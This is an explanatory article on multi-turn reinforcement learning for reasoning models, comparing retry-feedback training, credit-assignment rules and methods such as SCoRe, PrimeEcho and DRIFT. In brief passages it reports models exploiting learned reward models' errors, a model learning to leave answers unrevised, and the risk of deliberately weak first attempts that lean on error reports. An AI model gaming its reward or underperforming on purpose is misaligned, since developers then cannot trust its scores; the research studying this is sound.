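# Should feedback from an environment or a person be part of reasoning training?

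## What does it mean to train a reasoning model under the conditions it will be used in?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers. Developers build this ability mainly with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. An attempt normally ends at the first final answer. But people using the finished model read the answer, try it out, object to it and ask for another, all within one conversation. In *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) asked whether training should change to resemble that use. Their test replaced the user with an automatic check, which raises the question of whether such a check can stand in for a person.

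### One problem in training

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) includes a problem about remainders. If n leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7, what remainder does (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) leave? Setting n = 2 gives 4 × 6 × 8 = 192, which equals 27 × 7 + 3, so the answer is 3. For training, the developer stores this answer in an answer key. The model then produces a group of complete attempts, or rollouts, each with its own working and final answer. A verifier, here a few lines of code, gives each rollout a 1 if its final answer matches the key and a 0 if it doesn't.

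*Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024) named this procedure reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a verification function. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used the same kind of score. A rule checked the model's boxed maths answers, and a compiler ran its code against test cases. DeepSeek-AI did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that a model under heavy training learns to exploit the reward model's errors. Trained only on rule-based scores for correctness and format, its R1-Zero model improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition.

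A bare 1 or 0 does not settle how hard to push the weights. Success on a problem that the model always solves carries no news, while a rare success carries a lot. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, therefore compares each score with the others in its group. If G rollouts earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

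where μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation.

DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 rollouts per question. Suppose that 4 of the 16 reach the correct answer, 3, and score 1, while the other 12 get it wrong and score 0. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct rollouts and lowers it for those in the wrong ones, in proportion to these advantages and within limits on how far one update may move the model. If 12 rollouts were correct, the advantages would be about +0.58 and −1.73. If all 16 or none were correct, every score would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the problem in that round.

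An older algorithm, PPO, gets its baseline from a separate network, the critic, which is typically about as large as the model itself. GRPO needs no critic. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) summarizes the idea as "let a question's other answers be the baseline." (Liu, Song and colleagues print the formula with the maximum in place of the mean, presumably by mistake, since no answer could then score above zero.) Shao and colleagues at first used GRPO with a learned reward model; combining it with 0/1 correctness scores has since become standard. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) has the same formula with a small constant added to the denominator, and many of the refinements that *One Offset, Two Directions* (2026) surveys change the baseline or the scaling but keep the group.

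### The same problem in a conversation

When Kumar and colleagues gave the remainder problem to one of their models, it correctly got to 192 but gave the remainder as 1. In training, that rollout would score 0 and end, whereas in a conversation the user says that the answer is wrong, and the model continues with the question, its faulty solution and the complaint in its context. In the second attempt they print, the model reduced the 8 to 1 before multiplying, got 24, and arrived at 3. Their prompt was weaker than a complaint, because they told the model only that there might be an error, and they did so after right answers as well as wrong ones.

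Liu, Song and colleagues divide such exchanges into turns and steps. A turn covers everything the model does up to a final answer and ends with feedback on that answer. Each step within a turn consists of a new input, such as the question or a tool's reply, and the model's response to it. If the model reads the question and calls a calculator to reduce 192, then reads the result and answers, it has taken two steps in one turn. Usage varies between papers. *UI-Copilot* (2026), which is about agents that operate a screen, applies "multi-turn" to a series of actions under a single instruction, but those actions are steps under Liu, Song and colleagues' definition.

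What the model has in view when it begins turn t is its state. With q for the question, a for answers and f for feedback,

$$s_t = (q, a_1, f_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, f_{t-1})$$

so that the first state s₁ is the question alone, and s₂ adds one failed answer and one piece of feedback. This is the notation, near enough, of two groups that train models on retries: Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* (a different Liu), and Mu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*. In both set-ups a verifier checks each answer. A correct answer ends the rollout. After a wrong one the training program appends a short fixed message to the history, and the model tries again until it succeeds or runs out of turns.

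### The argument for matching training to use

The case for putting feedback into training rollouts has three premises.

1. Single-turn training scores answers only in the first state. How the model behaves in later states is left to generalisation.
2. Conversations in deployment reach those later states.
3. Generalisation falls short: the model behaves worse there than it would if training had taken it there.

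So training should visit the later states too.

The first premise is true by construction. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, write down the two objectives. With R(q, a) for the score of answer a, and T turns at most, they amount to

$$J_{\text{single}} = \mathbb{E}\,[R(q, a_1)], \qquad J_{\text{multi}} = \mathbb{E}\,\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(q, a_t)\Big]$$

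The left-hand objective does not depend on what the model does after it is told that its answer was wrong. Single-turn training will still change that behaviour, because the same weights produce the first answer and the fifth, but it does so without scoring any later turn.

Usage data support the second premise. In the pilot of *MonitrLLM* (2026), a project that collects people's own reports on their conversations with language models, 61.5% of all conversations and 80% of those about coding had at least one follow-up prompt. Participants reported failure in 30% of the conversations with follow-ups and in 12% of those without. In *PersonaForge* (2026), users explicitly signalled an error in 38.7% of multi-turn agent sessions. By far the most common complaint was that the agent had lost track of the context, which was more than three times as common as complaints about a wrong approach. Later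 states are therefore common in use, but a bare "wrong, try again" after a maths answer is only a small part of them.

The dispute is mostly about the third premise, which is the empirical one. Statisticians call the underlying worry covariate shift, meaning that a system's inputs in use come from a different distribution than its training inputs. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, applied this idea to chat models. Developers often train these on the last reply of a stored conversation whose earlier replies came from some other model. Such training does include late states, but only ones that another model's replies led to. Gao and colleagues instead sample conversations from the current version of the model being trained. They prove that the resulting model can compete with any policy whose states the training has covered, up to an error that grows with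 the coverage ratio, which is how much more often that policy visits a state than the training does. Single-turn training never samples s₂, so the ratio is infinite for later turns and this kind of guarantee does not apply to them.

A model can behave well even without a guarantee that it will. Similarly, *UI-Copilot* shows mathematically that training on histories the model did not generate gives a biased gradient for the deployment objective. This means the training and deployment objectives differ, but how much the model loses from the difference has to be measured. Kumar and colleagues measured a loss of this sort when they fine-tuned a model on a fixed set of wrong first answers and their corrections. As training went on, the model became better at correcting the original model's wrong answers, even on new problems, but markedly worse at correcting its own. This result is evidence that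 training should reach later states through the model's own mistakes, more than evidence about whether training should reach those states at all.

*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, reports that further single-turn training of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model that already reasons at length, only slightly improved its use of corrections across turns. The experiment addresses an objection the paper raises to its own project, that single-turn training may already teach a model to use feedback. There is a decent reason for the objection. R1-Zero, trained only on single-turn scores, learned to stop in the middle of its working, write "wait", and recheck an earlier line. A model with that habit has already practised recovering from error, and the practice might carry over when the doubt comes from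 a user.

Liu, Wang and colleagues give a mechanism for why the habit might fail to carry over. They found that models after single-turn training often repeat the same wrong answer turn after turn, and they trace this to the way reinforcement learning concentrates probability on few answers. If q(y) is the probability of answer y, two independent samples coincide with probability

$$\sum_y q(y)^2 \;\ge\; e^{-H(q)}$$

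where H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are. A model that answers "1" to the remainder problem 80% of the time will give "1" twice running at least 64% of the time, if it ignores what the user said in between. The inequality is sound, but the "if" matters. Whether single-turn training leaves a model deaf to feedback is the point in dispute, and the inequality takes it as given.

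Broader measurements are mixed. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that the performance of 15 models dropped by an average of 39% across six tasks when simulated conversations took several turns instead of one. However, those conversations revealed the task piece by piece. The models guessed too early and then stuck with those guesses, which is a different failure from mishandling a correction on a fully stated problem. In a controlled comparison in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026), a small Qwen model scored 20.2 on the multi-turn part of a tool-use test after training only on single-turn data, and 15.9 after training only on multi-turn data. Each score comes from a single training run, but the result is the opposite of what premise 3 predicts.

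The three premises support the conclusion only if visiting later states in training sacrifices little elsewhere. Song and colleagues point out that users want a good answer the first time, and they found that ordinary multi-turn training improved second answers but gave little gain on first ones. Mu and colleagues stress the extra computation, since every update requires the model to generate whole conversations instead of single answers. If the compute budget is fixed, a developer who trains the model more in s₂ has to train it less in s₁.

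### Feedback that the model reads and feedback that changes its weights

"Feedback" has two meanings in this debate. With feedback as reward, a verifier's score for a rollout, such as 0, is used to compute the advantage and update the weights, but the model never receives it as input. With feedback as observation, a user's message, such as "that's wrong", enters the history and affects the next answer without changing the weights.

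In their survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction, based on how long the effect of feedback lasts. A message such as "step 3 has an error" redirects one episode and leaves the model unchanged for the next task, while a judgment that a training algorithm converts into a model update affects every later conversation. They add that the same words can have either effect, depending on when the system uses them.

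Single-turn training uses feedback only as a reward. Multi-turn training also uses it as an observation that the model reads, and usually gets both from one check. For example, the verifier finds that the answer is not 3, the training program writes "try again" into the history, and the score for the whole rollout depends on what follows. Klissarov and colleagues named their method Reinforcement Learning with Language Feedback, or RL²F, after the two signals. But the reward does not guarantee that the model will use the observation. Song and colleagues note that the multi-turn objective would still be well defined if meaningless tokens replaced the feedback, and that a model might learn to ignore what it reads.

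The two roles, observation and reward, are also separate in deployment. A user's complaint is normally only an observation, and it is lost when the conversation ends. It becomes a reward only if the developer collects it. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes one such cycle, in which the developer releases the model to real users, records whole conversations with their outcomes, retrains the model on the batch, and releases it again.

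Either kind of feedback can come from a verifier, an environment or a person, and each source provides different information. A verifier has the right answer, or a test for it, but returns only a verdict. An environment such as a compiler can't judge whether the output is what anyone wanted, but it reports what happened, for instance that line 12 failed with a type error, which can be more useful to the model than a verdict. A person knows at least roughly what they wanted, but may be mistaken about the mathematics, may not check the answer, and may complain about its tone when the actual problem is an arithmetic error.

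Sources of feedback also differ in when they are available. Song and colleagues observe that a model can often run code during use as well as in training, whereas most human feedback is absent when the model has to answer. An error message from code the model runs before answering is part of a step, while a person's reaction to the answer ends a turn. Test suites don't fit neatly into either category, because a developer can score a rollout by the tests it passes and also add the failures to the history for the model to read. Mathematics has no such natural environment. Liu, Wang and colleagues say the only signal is often whether the final answer was correct, which is why the maths experiments rely so heavily on verifiers paired with a stock phrase.

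### Three ways to count success

First-answer accuracy is the share of problems that the model solves with its first answer. Pass@K is the share that it solves in at least one of K independent attempts, each starting from only the question. K-turn accuracy, which Liu, Wang and colleagues call Succ@K, is the share that it solves within K successive attempts in one conversation, with feedback after each failure.

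Pass@K and K-turn accuracy can be compared because both allow K attempts. A model that solves a given problem one time in four has about a 90% chance of solving it at least once in eight independent attempts. If it did no better over eight turns with feedback, the feedback would have added nothing. But a higher K-turn accuracy does not prove better reasoning, as Liu, Song and colleagues warn, because even feedback that says only "wrong" rules out an answer. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random has a Pass@4 of 68%. If it avoids options it has already tried, its 4-turn accuracy is 100%.

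K-turn accuracy also assumes that somebody reliable says when to stop. It cannot fall as K grows, because the conversation ends at the first correct answer. Kumar and colleagues measured second answers without stopping at correct first ones. Before any training in self-correction, their base model solved 52.6% of competition maths problems at the first attempt and 41.4% at the second. When asked to look again, it corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of the problems and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 15.8%.

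### Two questions and the answers on offer

Liu, Song and colleagues ask whether reasoning ability from single-turn training extends to conversations with several turns, and whether developers should include human feedback in reasoning training so that training matches use. The first question is whether premise 3 is true. If the ability does extend, the main reason to include human feedback is gone, but practice with feedback might still improve a model that copes without it.

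They argue that single-turn training is enough, at least when the first message contains everything needed to solve the problem. They support this with an experiment on school arithmetic. They also reason that someone who has made a mistake in a calculation can redo it from the question, and that the failed attempt adds little information beyond the fact that it was wrong.

Liu, Wang and colleagues, and later Klissarov and colleagues, accept premise 3 and conclude that models need feedback during their training rollouts. Neither group thinks the feedback has to come from a person. Liu, Wang and colleagues use a verifier to trigger a fixed "try again" message. Klissarov and colleagues use a second copy of the model, which can see the reference solution, to write hints.

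A third answer is that the feedback has to come from real use. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that when models revised their responses, a larger share of their changes were substantive rather than stylistic if they had the user's actual comments. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) gives more qualified support. It used a language model to play the user during training, and the resulting assistants consistently matched or beat those from single-turn training only when the simulated user was sufficiently human-like. The single-turn baseline was strong because it was trained to write one reply at a time to the opening portions of real conversations. Its training therefore included real people's messages from beyond the first turn, but not the consequences of its own replies.

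The first answer rejects premise 3 for a class of tasks. The second and third accept it but disagree about the conclusion that "training should visit the later states", which does not specify how closely states produced by a verifier and a stock phrase resemble those that users create.

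## How is feedback put into a training rollout, and what gets rewarded?

To put feedback into a training rollout, a developer needs a program that plays the user when an answer fails and a rule for dividing the reward among the rollout's several answers. Groups that train models on retries largely agree on the program but disagree on the rule, which affects both how good the model's first answers become and what it does after a complaint.

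### The retry loop

The simplest version is Unary Feedback as Observation (UFO), which Liu, Wang and colleagues published in July 2025. It needs only a set of questions and an answer key.

On the remainder problem, with a limit of three turns, the model might first answer 1. The verifier finds that this doesn't match the key, and the training program appends "try again". The model reads the whole history and answers 5, which brings the same message. Its third answer, 3, is correct and ends the rollout. A third wrong answer would have ended it in failure. The feedback is "unary" because "try again" is the only message the model can get, since a correct answer ends the rollout without a confirmation. For each update, Liu, Wang and colleagues drew 8 problems and generated 16 rollouts per problem. They tried limits of 1, 5 and 10 turns.

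Liu, Song and colleagues ran the same loop on GSM8K, which contains school arithmetic problems. Their feedback message covers formatting errors as well as wrong answers, and tells the model to "reflect on your answer and try again." They use no human feedback because, they argue, reinforcement learning already aims at what users want, so the source of the reward can also supply the feedback. For arithmetic with an answer key, this assumes that a user would object exactly when the verifier rejects an answer.

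*Interaction System for Multi-turn RL Training*, part of the documentation for the open-source training library verl, includes a working feedback loop for GSM8K. After each answer, the code returns a decision to stop or continue, a message for the model and a score. If the answer is wrong, the code continues the rollout, asks the model to reflect and try again, and returns a score of 0. The sample configuration allows ten turns. To use other questions, a developer stores the correct answer with each one and swaps in a suitable scoring function.

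Other groups vary the contents of the retry prompt. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the model writes programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier tries to prove that a program meets its specification. The retry prompt contains the original problem, the most recent failed program and the verifier's diagnostics, but no earlier failures. This keeps the history short, but the prompt doesn't show whether the model is repeating a mistake from two attempts ago.

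*MulFeRL* (2026) changes when feedback appears. The model first generates a group of single answers, and feedback is added only if all of them fail. The model then generates a new group with that feedback in view, and this repeats until a group provides a usable signal. The training program updates the model on that group and drops the problem. The method is designed this way because, in GRPO, a group with equal scores provides no training signal. Feedback here serves more to extract a signal from a hard problem than to imitate a conversation.

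In the standard loop, training updates the model only on the tokens it wrote. The question and the "try again" messages influence what it writes next, but training doesn't teach it to produce them.

### A successful rollout contains wrong answers

Suppose the model answers 1 and then 3 in a two-turn rollout on the remainder problem, and the rollout earns a reward of 1. The update should reinforce the second answer, but it is less clear what it should do to the tokens that led to the first. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

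Liu, Song and colleagues compared three schemes:

- UACR (Update at All responses with Consistent Reward) gives the rollout a 1 if its last answer is correct, and applies the resulting advantage to every answer in it, including the wrong ones.
- ULCR (Update at Last response with Consistent Reward) uses the same reward but updates only on the last answer.
- UADR (Update at All responses with Decay Reward) updates on every answer, but pays less for a success that took more turns.

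UACR did better than ULCR, both over eight turns and on independent attempts, even though ULCR seems the more sensible of the first two because it never reinforces an answer that the verifier rejected. Liu, Song and colleagues call this result counterintuitive.

It is less surprising in the light of a calculation by Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Correct*, who take K-turn accuracy as the objective. Let rᵢ be 1 if attempt i is correct and 0 if not, and let Vᵢ be the chance that the model succeeds on some later attempt after failing on this one. The credit that attempt i deserves is then

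$$c_i = r_i + (1 - r_i)\,V_i$$

A correct attempt should get full credit, and a wrong one should get credit equal to the chance that the model recovers from it. UACR approximates this through random sampling. If the model recovers from the answer "1" in 60% of the rollouts where it appears, UACR gives that answer a credit of 1 in those rollouts and 0 in the rest, which averages to 0.6. Ildiz and colleagues prove that crediting whole rollouts this way gives the correct gradient on average, but with more noise than scoring each attempt by its own cᵢ.

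ULCR omits part of that gradient. When the limit is two or more turns, a wrong first answer is never the last answer, so ULCR never directly lowers its probability, even if every later attempt also fails. This could explain why UACR performed better, although Liu, Song and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The formula also shows a weakness in K-turn accuracy as an objective. Training favours a right first answer over a wrong one by only 1 − V₁, which shrinks as the model gets better at recovering from mistakes. If the model recovers from 90% of its first mistakes, the difference is 0.1.

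A developer could instead score each attempt by its own verdict, 0 for the answer "1" and 1 for the answer "3". Ildiz and colleagues call this the naive attempt-level method and show that it gives early attempts too much weight for the K-turn objective. If the model corrects half of its first mistakes, a right first answer raises the chance of eventual success by only half, but the naive method counts it in full. Their own method, CAL-GRPO, multiplies each attempt's contribution by the estimated chance that all later attempts would fail:

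$$w_i = \prod_{j=i+1}^{K} (1 - \hat\rho_j)$$

Here ρ̂ⱼ is the success rate on attempt j among the other rollouts in the group that reached attempt j. In a two-attempt experiment on MATH, a set of competition problems, CAL-GRPO had the highest two-turn accuracy, mainly because its second answers improved. The naive method came second and needed the fewest attempts, while whole-rollout credit came last. The naive method's bias is an error only if the goal is K-turn accuracy, so a developer who cares more about the first answer may prefer that method.

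When a verifier returns graded scores, rewarding each turn by its score can also credit a turn that made the program worse. If three successive programs pass 40%, 70% and 60% of their tests, the third scores higher than the first but undoes some of the second's progress. *TCPO* (2026) therefore compares each turn's score with the best earlier score, so that credit measures what the turn contributed rather than the quality of its output.

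### Paying less for a late success

UADR rewards a success on turn t with 1/log₂(t+1). UFO multiplies the success reward by a constant factor γ with each additional turn, but its text and diagram start the exponent at different values. The text uses γᵗ and counts turns from 1, so at γ = 0.5 an immediate success would receive 0.5, while the diagram counts from 0, so it would receive 1. The figures below follow the diagram and use γᵗ⁻¹, with turns counted from 1. Switching between the two versions multiplies every success reward by the same factor, which GRPO's scaling would cancel, but it changes the size of those rewards relative to UFO's separate penalty for repetition.

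The reward for solving a problem on turn 1 is then 1 under all three schemes. For turns 2 and 3, it stays at 1 under a constant reward, drops to 0.63 and 0.50 under UADR, and drops to 0.5 and 0.25 under halving. How each reward affects training depends on the other rollouts in its group. The table shows the rewards for four rollouts, one of which never succeeds, with GRPO advantages in brackets.

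| Rollout | Constant reward | 1/log₂(t+1) | Halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved on turn 1 | 1 (+0.58) | 1 (+1.30) | 1 (+1.52) |
| Solved on turn 2 | 1 (+0.58) | 0.63 (+0.27) | 0.50 (+0.17) |
| Solved on turn 3 | 1 (+0.58) | 0.50 (−0.09) | 0.25 (−0.51) |
| Never solved | 0 (−1.73) | 0 (−1.49) | 0 (−1.18) |

The constant reward reinforces the wrong first answers in the second and third rollouts as strongly as the right one in the first. Without the failed rollout, all the scores would equal 1 and the model would learn nothing, even though two of its three first answers were wrong. Both decaying rewards score the immediate success clearly higher than the other rollouts. Halving also turns the third rollout into a bad example, so if the update covers every answer, it makes the correct third answer less likely along with the two mistakes before it.

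UFO largely avoids that side effect because Liu, Wang and colleagues trained with PPO. PPO's critic estimates how much reward to expect from each state, so a correct third answer can be compared with the low reward expected after two failures instead of with a rollout that succeeded on the first try.

In their experiments, constant, linearly falling and halving rewards produced similar success rates, but halving reduced the number of actions per episode by about 10%. Liu, Song and colleagues found that UADR harmed single-turn performance less than their two constant-reward schemes did. Both results fit the extra reward each scheme gives for a correct first answer. If a wrong first answer always led to a correct second one, answering correctly the first time would add nothing to the reward under the constant scheme, 0.37 under UADR and 0.5 under halving.

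UFO's second adjustment discourages the model from giving the same wrong answer again. If a rollout has T turns and E different answers, it loses

$$\lambda\left(1 - \frac{E}{T}\right)$$

where λ is a weight that the developer sets. The answers 1, 1 and 3 cost λ/3. Five identical wrong answers cost 0.8λ, and five different wrong answers cost nothing. During training, the share of non-repeated answers rose from 80% to over 90%. Liu, Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned to explore and reflect. It might have, but the penalty compares only final answers, so a new guess avoids it just as well as a new line of reasoning.

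### Models that won't revise and models that rely on revision

Kumar and colleagues had encountered the repetition problem in 2024, in a harder setting where the model gets no outside feedback. Their method, SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), trains a model to correct its own answers. The model gets the same prompt after right and wrong answers, so it has to judge whether to change anything. A verifier scores the answers during training, but the model's input never includes the scores.

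Kumar and colleagues tried ordinary multi-turn reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning on stored corrections had taught the model little self-correction. The model's first and second answers both improved, but the gap between them didn't grow, because the model soon learned to leave its first answer unchanged. The researchers explain that two strategies can earn equally high rewards on the training problems. The model can improve its answer on the second attempt, or it can give the best possible answer at once and repeat it, which the reward does nothing to discourage.

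SCoRe separates the two in stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer, and a strong penalty keeps the model's first answers close to those of the original model. The only way to earn more is then to revise better. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second one's reward:

$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

The multiplier α is ideally greater than 1. With α = 2, correcting a wrong answer earns the second turn 1 + 2 = 3, keeping a right answer earns 1, and changing a right answer to a wrong one earns −2. The bonus is credited to the second answer. If training credited the first answer with the total reward from both turns, a wrong answer followed by a right one would earn 3 and two right answers only 2, so the model would earn the most by getting the first answer wrong.

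SCoRe raised the accuracy of the model's first answers on MATH from 52.6% to 60.0%, and its second answers reached 64.4%. The model changed a right answer to a wrong one on 1.4% of problems, down from 15.8%. Without the first training stage, the gain from first to second answer fell from 4.4 points to 2.2, and without the bonus it fell to 2.6. A version with single-turn training scored slightly higher on first answers, at 61.8%, but dropped to 59.4% on second answers. Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of correction, which they attribute to infrastructure limits.

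The problem is easier in later retry methods. If a verifier triggers a complaint only after a real error, the model doesn't have to decide whether to revise. UFO also penalizes repetition directly.

The opposite danger is that a model learns to revise well but neglects its first answer. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) discuss this in *MusaCoder* for models that write GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run a neural network's operations on a graphics chip. Their verifier compiles each kernel, tests it, checks for forbidden shortcuts and measures its speed, and returns an error report if something fails. They argue that rewarding the final or best turn would encourage a model to make weak first attempts and then rely heavily on these reports. That would be inefficient in use, since every extra turn requires another round of compiling and testing.

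Their reward, PrimeEcho, is therefore tied to the first answer. If s₁ is its score and sₖ the score on turn k, the rollout earns

$$R = \alpha\,s_1 + (1-\alpha)\max_k s_k + b_{\text{early}}$$

with α = 0.75 and at most three turns. The last term is a bonus for success on the first turn and a smaller or zero one for success on the second. A kernel that fails to compile scores −1, and a correct one scores 1 plus something for speed. Leaving out both extras, a failed first kernel followed by a correct one earns 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 = −0.5. An immediate success earns 1 and a rollout that never gets anywhere earns −1.

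Cheng and colleagues then update the model only on the tokens of the first answer. The later turns affect the reward but are not reinforced, so they serve as a kind of test of the first answer. A draft with a missing header file is easier to repair than one with the wrong algorithm, so PrimeEcho gives it more credit. This is almost the reverse of ULCR, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that the model gets no direct training in repair. To partly make up for this, when all attempts at a task fail, the training program stores the task with one failed kernel and its error report, and later presents them together as a repair exercise. The model trains on these exercises in full, but they make up only a small part of the data because too many might weaken its first answers.

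Removing PrimeEcho lowered the share of correct single attempts on KernelBench, a test of kernel writing, from 88.6% to 83.5%. This fits the argument but is weak evidence for the mechanism, because removing any other main component of the reinforcement learning stage also lowered the share by 4 to 8 points.

### Fresh rollouts and stored ones

All the methods so far, except SCoRe's first experiments with fixed data, generate new rollouts from the current model at every update. More turns require more computation because the model writes more answers and processes a longer history for each one. Harder problems also lead to more turns. With a limit of five turns, a model that succeeds on half of its attempts writes about 1.9 answers per rollout, while one that succeeds on a tenth writes about 4.1, if the attempts are independent. The hardest problems therefore take the most computation and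 give the fewest successes to learn from. Running a verifier adds more time. Each Dafny rollout could involve four generations and four verifier calls, and the multi-turn run needed a different training architecture from the single-turn run.

Mu and colleagues designed DRIFT (Decoupled Rollouts and Importance-Weighted Fine-Tuning), published in May 2026, to avoid this extra computation. The original model generates all the rollouts once, before training starts. The model then learns to reproduce these stored rollouts through ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that some rollouts have more weight than others.

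The weights come from a standard objective in reinforcement learning. Write τ for a whole rollout, R(τ) for its reward, p_θ for the distribution of rollouts from the model in training and p_ref for that of the original model. The objective is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}[R(\tau)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence measures how far the first distribution is from the second, and β sets the price of moving away from the original model. If the model could adopt any distribution at all, the best one would be

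$$p^*(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(\tau)}{\beta}\right)$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, the ideal model produces the same rollouts as the original one, but those with high rewards become exponentially more likely. Maximising J turns out to be the same as minimising KL(p_θ ‖ p*). Estimating that quantity takes fresh samples from p_θ, which is the expensive part. Mu and colleagues therefore minimise KL(p* ‖ p_θ) instead. This is an average over p*, and they can compute it from stored rollouts by giving each one the weight

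$$w(\tau) = \frac{\exp(R(\tau)/\beta)}{Z}$$

The two divergences have the same minimum if the model can represent p*. If it can't, Mu and colleagues prove only that the two divergences nearly agree close to p*.

DRIFT's reward for a success on turn L is γᴸ⁻¹, minus a repetition penalty taken from UFO. With DRIFT's setting of β = 0.1, the exponential greatly magnifies the difference between early and late successes. For the four rollouts in the table, ignoring the penalty, a γ of 0.5 gives the immediate success a weight of 3.97, the success on turn 2 a weight of 0.03, and the others almost nothing. A γ of 0.9 gives the three successes weights of 2.64, 0.97 and 0.39. On a problem that the original model sometimes solves on the first turn, a low γ would therefore make DRIFT almost a single-turn method, and the model would learn to revise mainly from problems whose first answers all failed.

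DRIFT applies the weight only to the last answer in a rollout, although the derivation calls for applying it to every answer. Mu and colleagues reason that the verifier rejected every earlier answer in a successful rollout, so giving those answers a large weight would train the model to imitate mistakes. The earlier answers remain in the context for the last one. They describe weighting only the last answer as an approximation that adds some bias but reduces noise, and they tested it on 500 MATH problems with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. With the same rollouts and weights, it reached higher accuracy and had a smoother training curve than weighting every answer.

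This seems to contradict the result of Liu, Song and colleagues, who used the same base model and found that updating on every answer was better. But the two algorithms handle failed rollouts differently. GRPO gives them negative advantages, so a wrong answer that is reinforced after a lucky recovery in one rollout is penalized when the recovery fails in another. DRIFT's weights are never negative, so updating on every answer would strongly reinforce a wrong first answer in a rescued rollout, and that answer would lose probability only as other answers became more likely. It therefore seems safer to update on every answer if the algorithm uses negative weights, and on the last answer if it doesn't. No experiment has yet varied both the algorithm and the choice of answers to update on using the same data.

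Mu and colleagues compared training times for 200 steps on two base models and two kinds of GPU, including the time for DRIFT's rollouts. As the turn limit rose, UFO became substantially slower, while DRIFT's training time stayed close to that of plain supervised fine-tuning. They report that DRIFT's accuracy was comparable to UFO's or better in most of their tests.

This saving limits exploration. DRIFT can make a useful behaviour more common only if it appears at least once in the original model's stored rollouts. If no stored rollout solves a problem and all have the same reward, each gets a weight of 1, and training only moves the model towards what it did before. Online training can do better over time, because a small improvement in one update changes which rollouts the model generates for the next.

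Stored histories also become outdated as the model's mistakes change, which undermined Kumar and colleagues' fine-tuning on fixed data. DRIFT has this problem too, but less so, because its target distribution stays tied to the original model. Mu and colleagues got a modest further gain when they stopped partway, generated new rollouts from the partly trained model and continued training on those.

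## Does training with "try again" beat single-turn training?

Training with "try again" usually beats single-turn training when the model gets several turns to answer. Four groups have tested both kinds of model with feedback. Three found that models trained with retries solved more problems, and the fourth found no clear difference. The groups disagree about how this training affects the first answer. Some of the published gains are smaller than they look, either because the test scored the two models differently or because a model can solve multiple-choice questions by elimination.

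### Repeated answers

Liu, Wang and colleagues first looked at how single-turn training affects later turns. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on problems derived from MATH, using PPO with one answer per rollout. Then they gave it five turns per problem, asking it to try again after each wrong answer. In about 70% of the cases where all five answers were wrong, the model gave the same answer each time.

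The 70% figure somewhat overstates the habit because it covers only problems that the model never solved. A model that varies its answers will solve some problems, which removes them from the count. The habit also exists before reinforcement learning. Liu, Wang and colleagues measured the share of distinct answers that public models gave over several turns, before and after other developers trained them with single-turn rewards. The share fell after training in every case, but by very different amounts. It fell from 38.0% to 15.4% for a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, from 78.0% to 65.7% for a 32-billion-parameter model, and only from 57.6% to 51.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO.

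They then trained the same 3-billion-parameter model with UFO, their retry loop, for the same 200 updates. On held-out problems from the same maths set, the original model solved 52.3% within five turns, the single-turn model 79.7% and the UFO model 88.5%. Single-turn training accounted for most of the improvement over the original model, but the UFO model failed on a little over 40% fewer problems than the single-turn model. Across five Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, UFO's advantage over single-turn training on this set ranged from 5.5 to 10.9 points.

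The skill transferred better in some directions than in others. Liu, Wang and colleagues also trained the 3-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and UFO raised five-turn success there from 38.3% to 44.2%. But on the three maths sets with free-form answers, the HotpotQA-trained UFO model scored between 0.3 points above and 4.1 points below the model trained with single turns. If UFO taught a general ability to reconsider, it should have raised the maths scores too.

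In another experiment, they replaced the feedback message with a blank one. Five-turn training with the message reached a peak more than 8% higher than training without it, and some of the gain remained when they left the message out of the tests. Even a blank message carries information in this set-up, because the conversation continues only after an error, and a model can learn over many rollouts that another turn means a wrong answer. Four different wordings of "incorrect, try again" gave about the same results.

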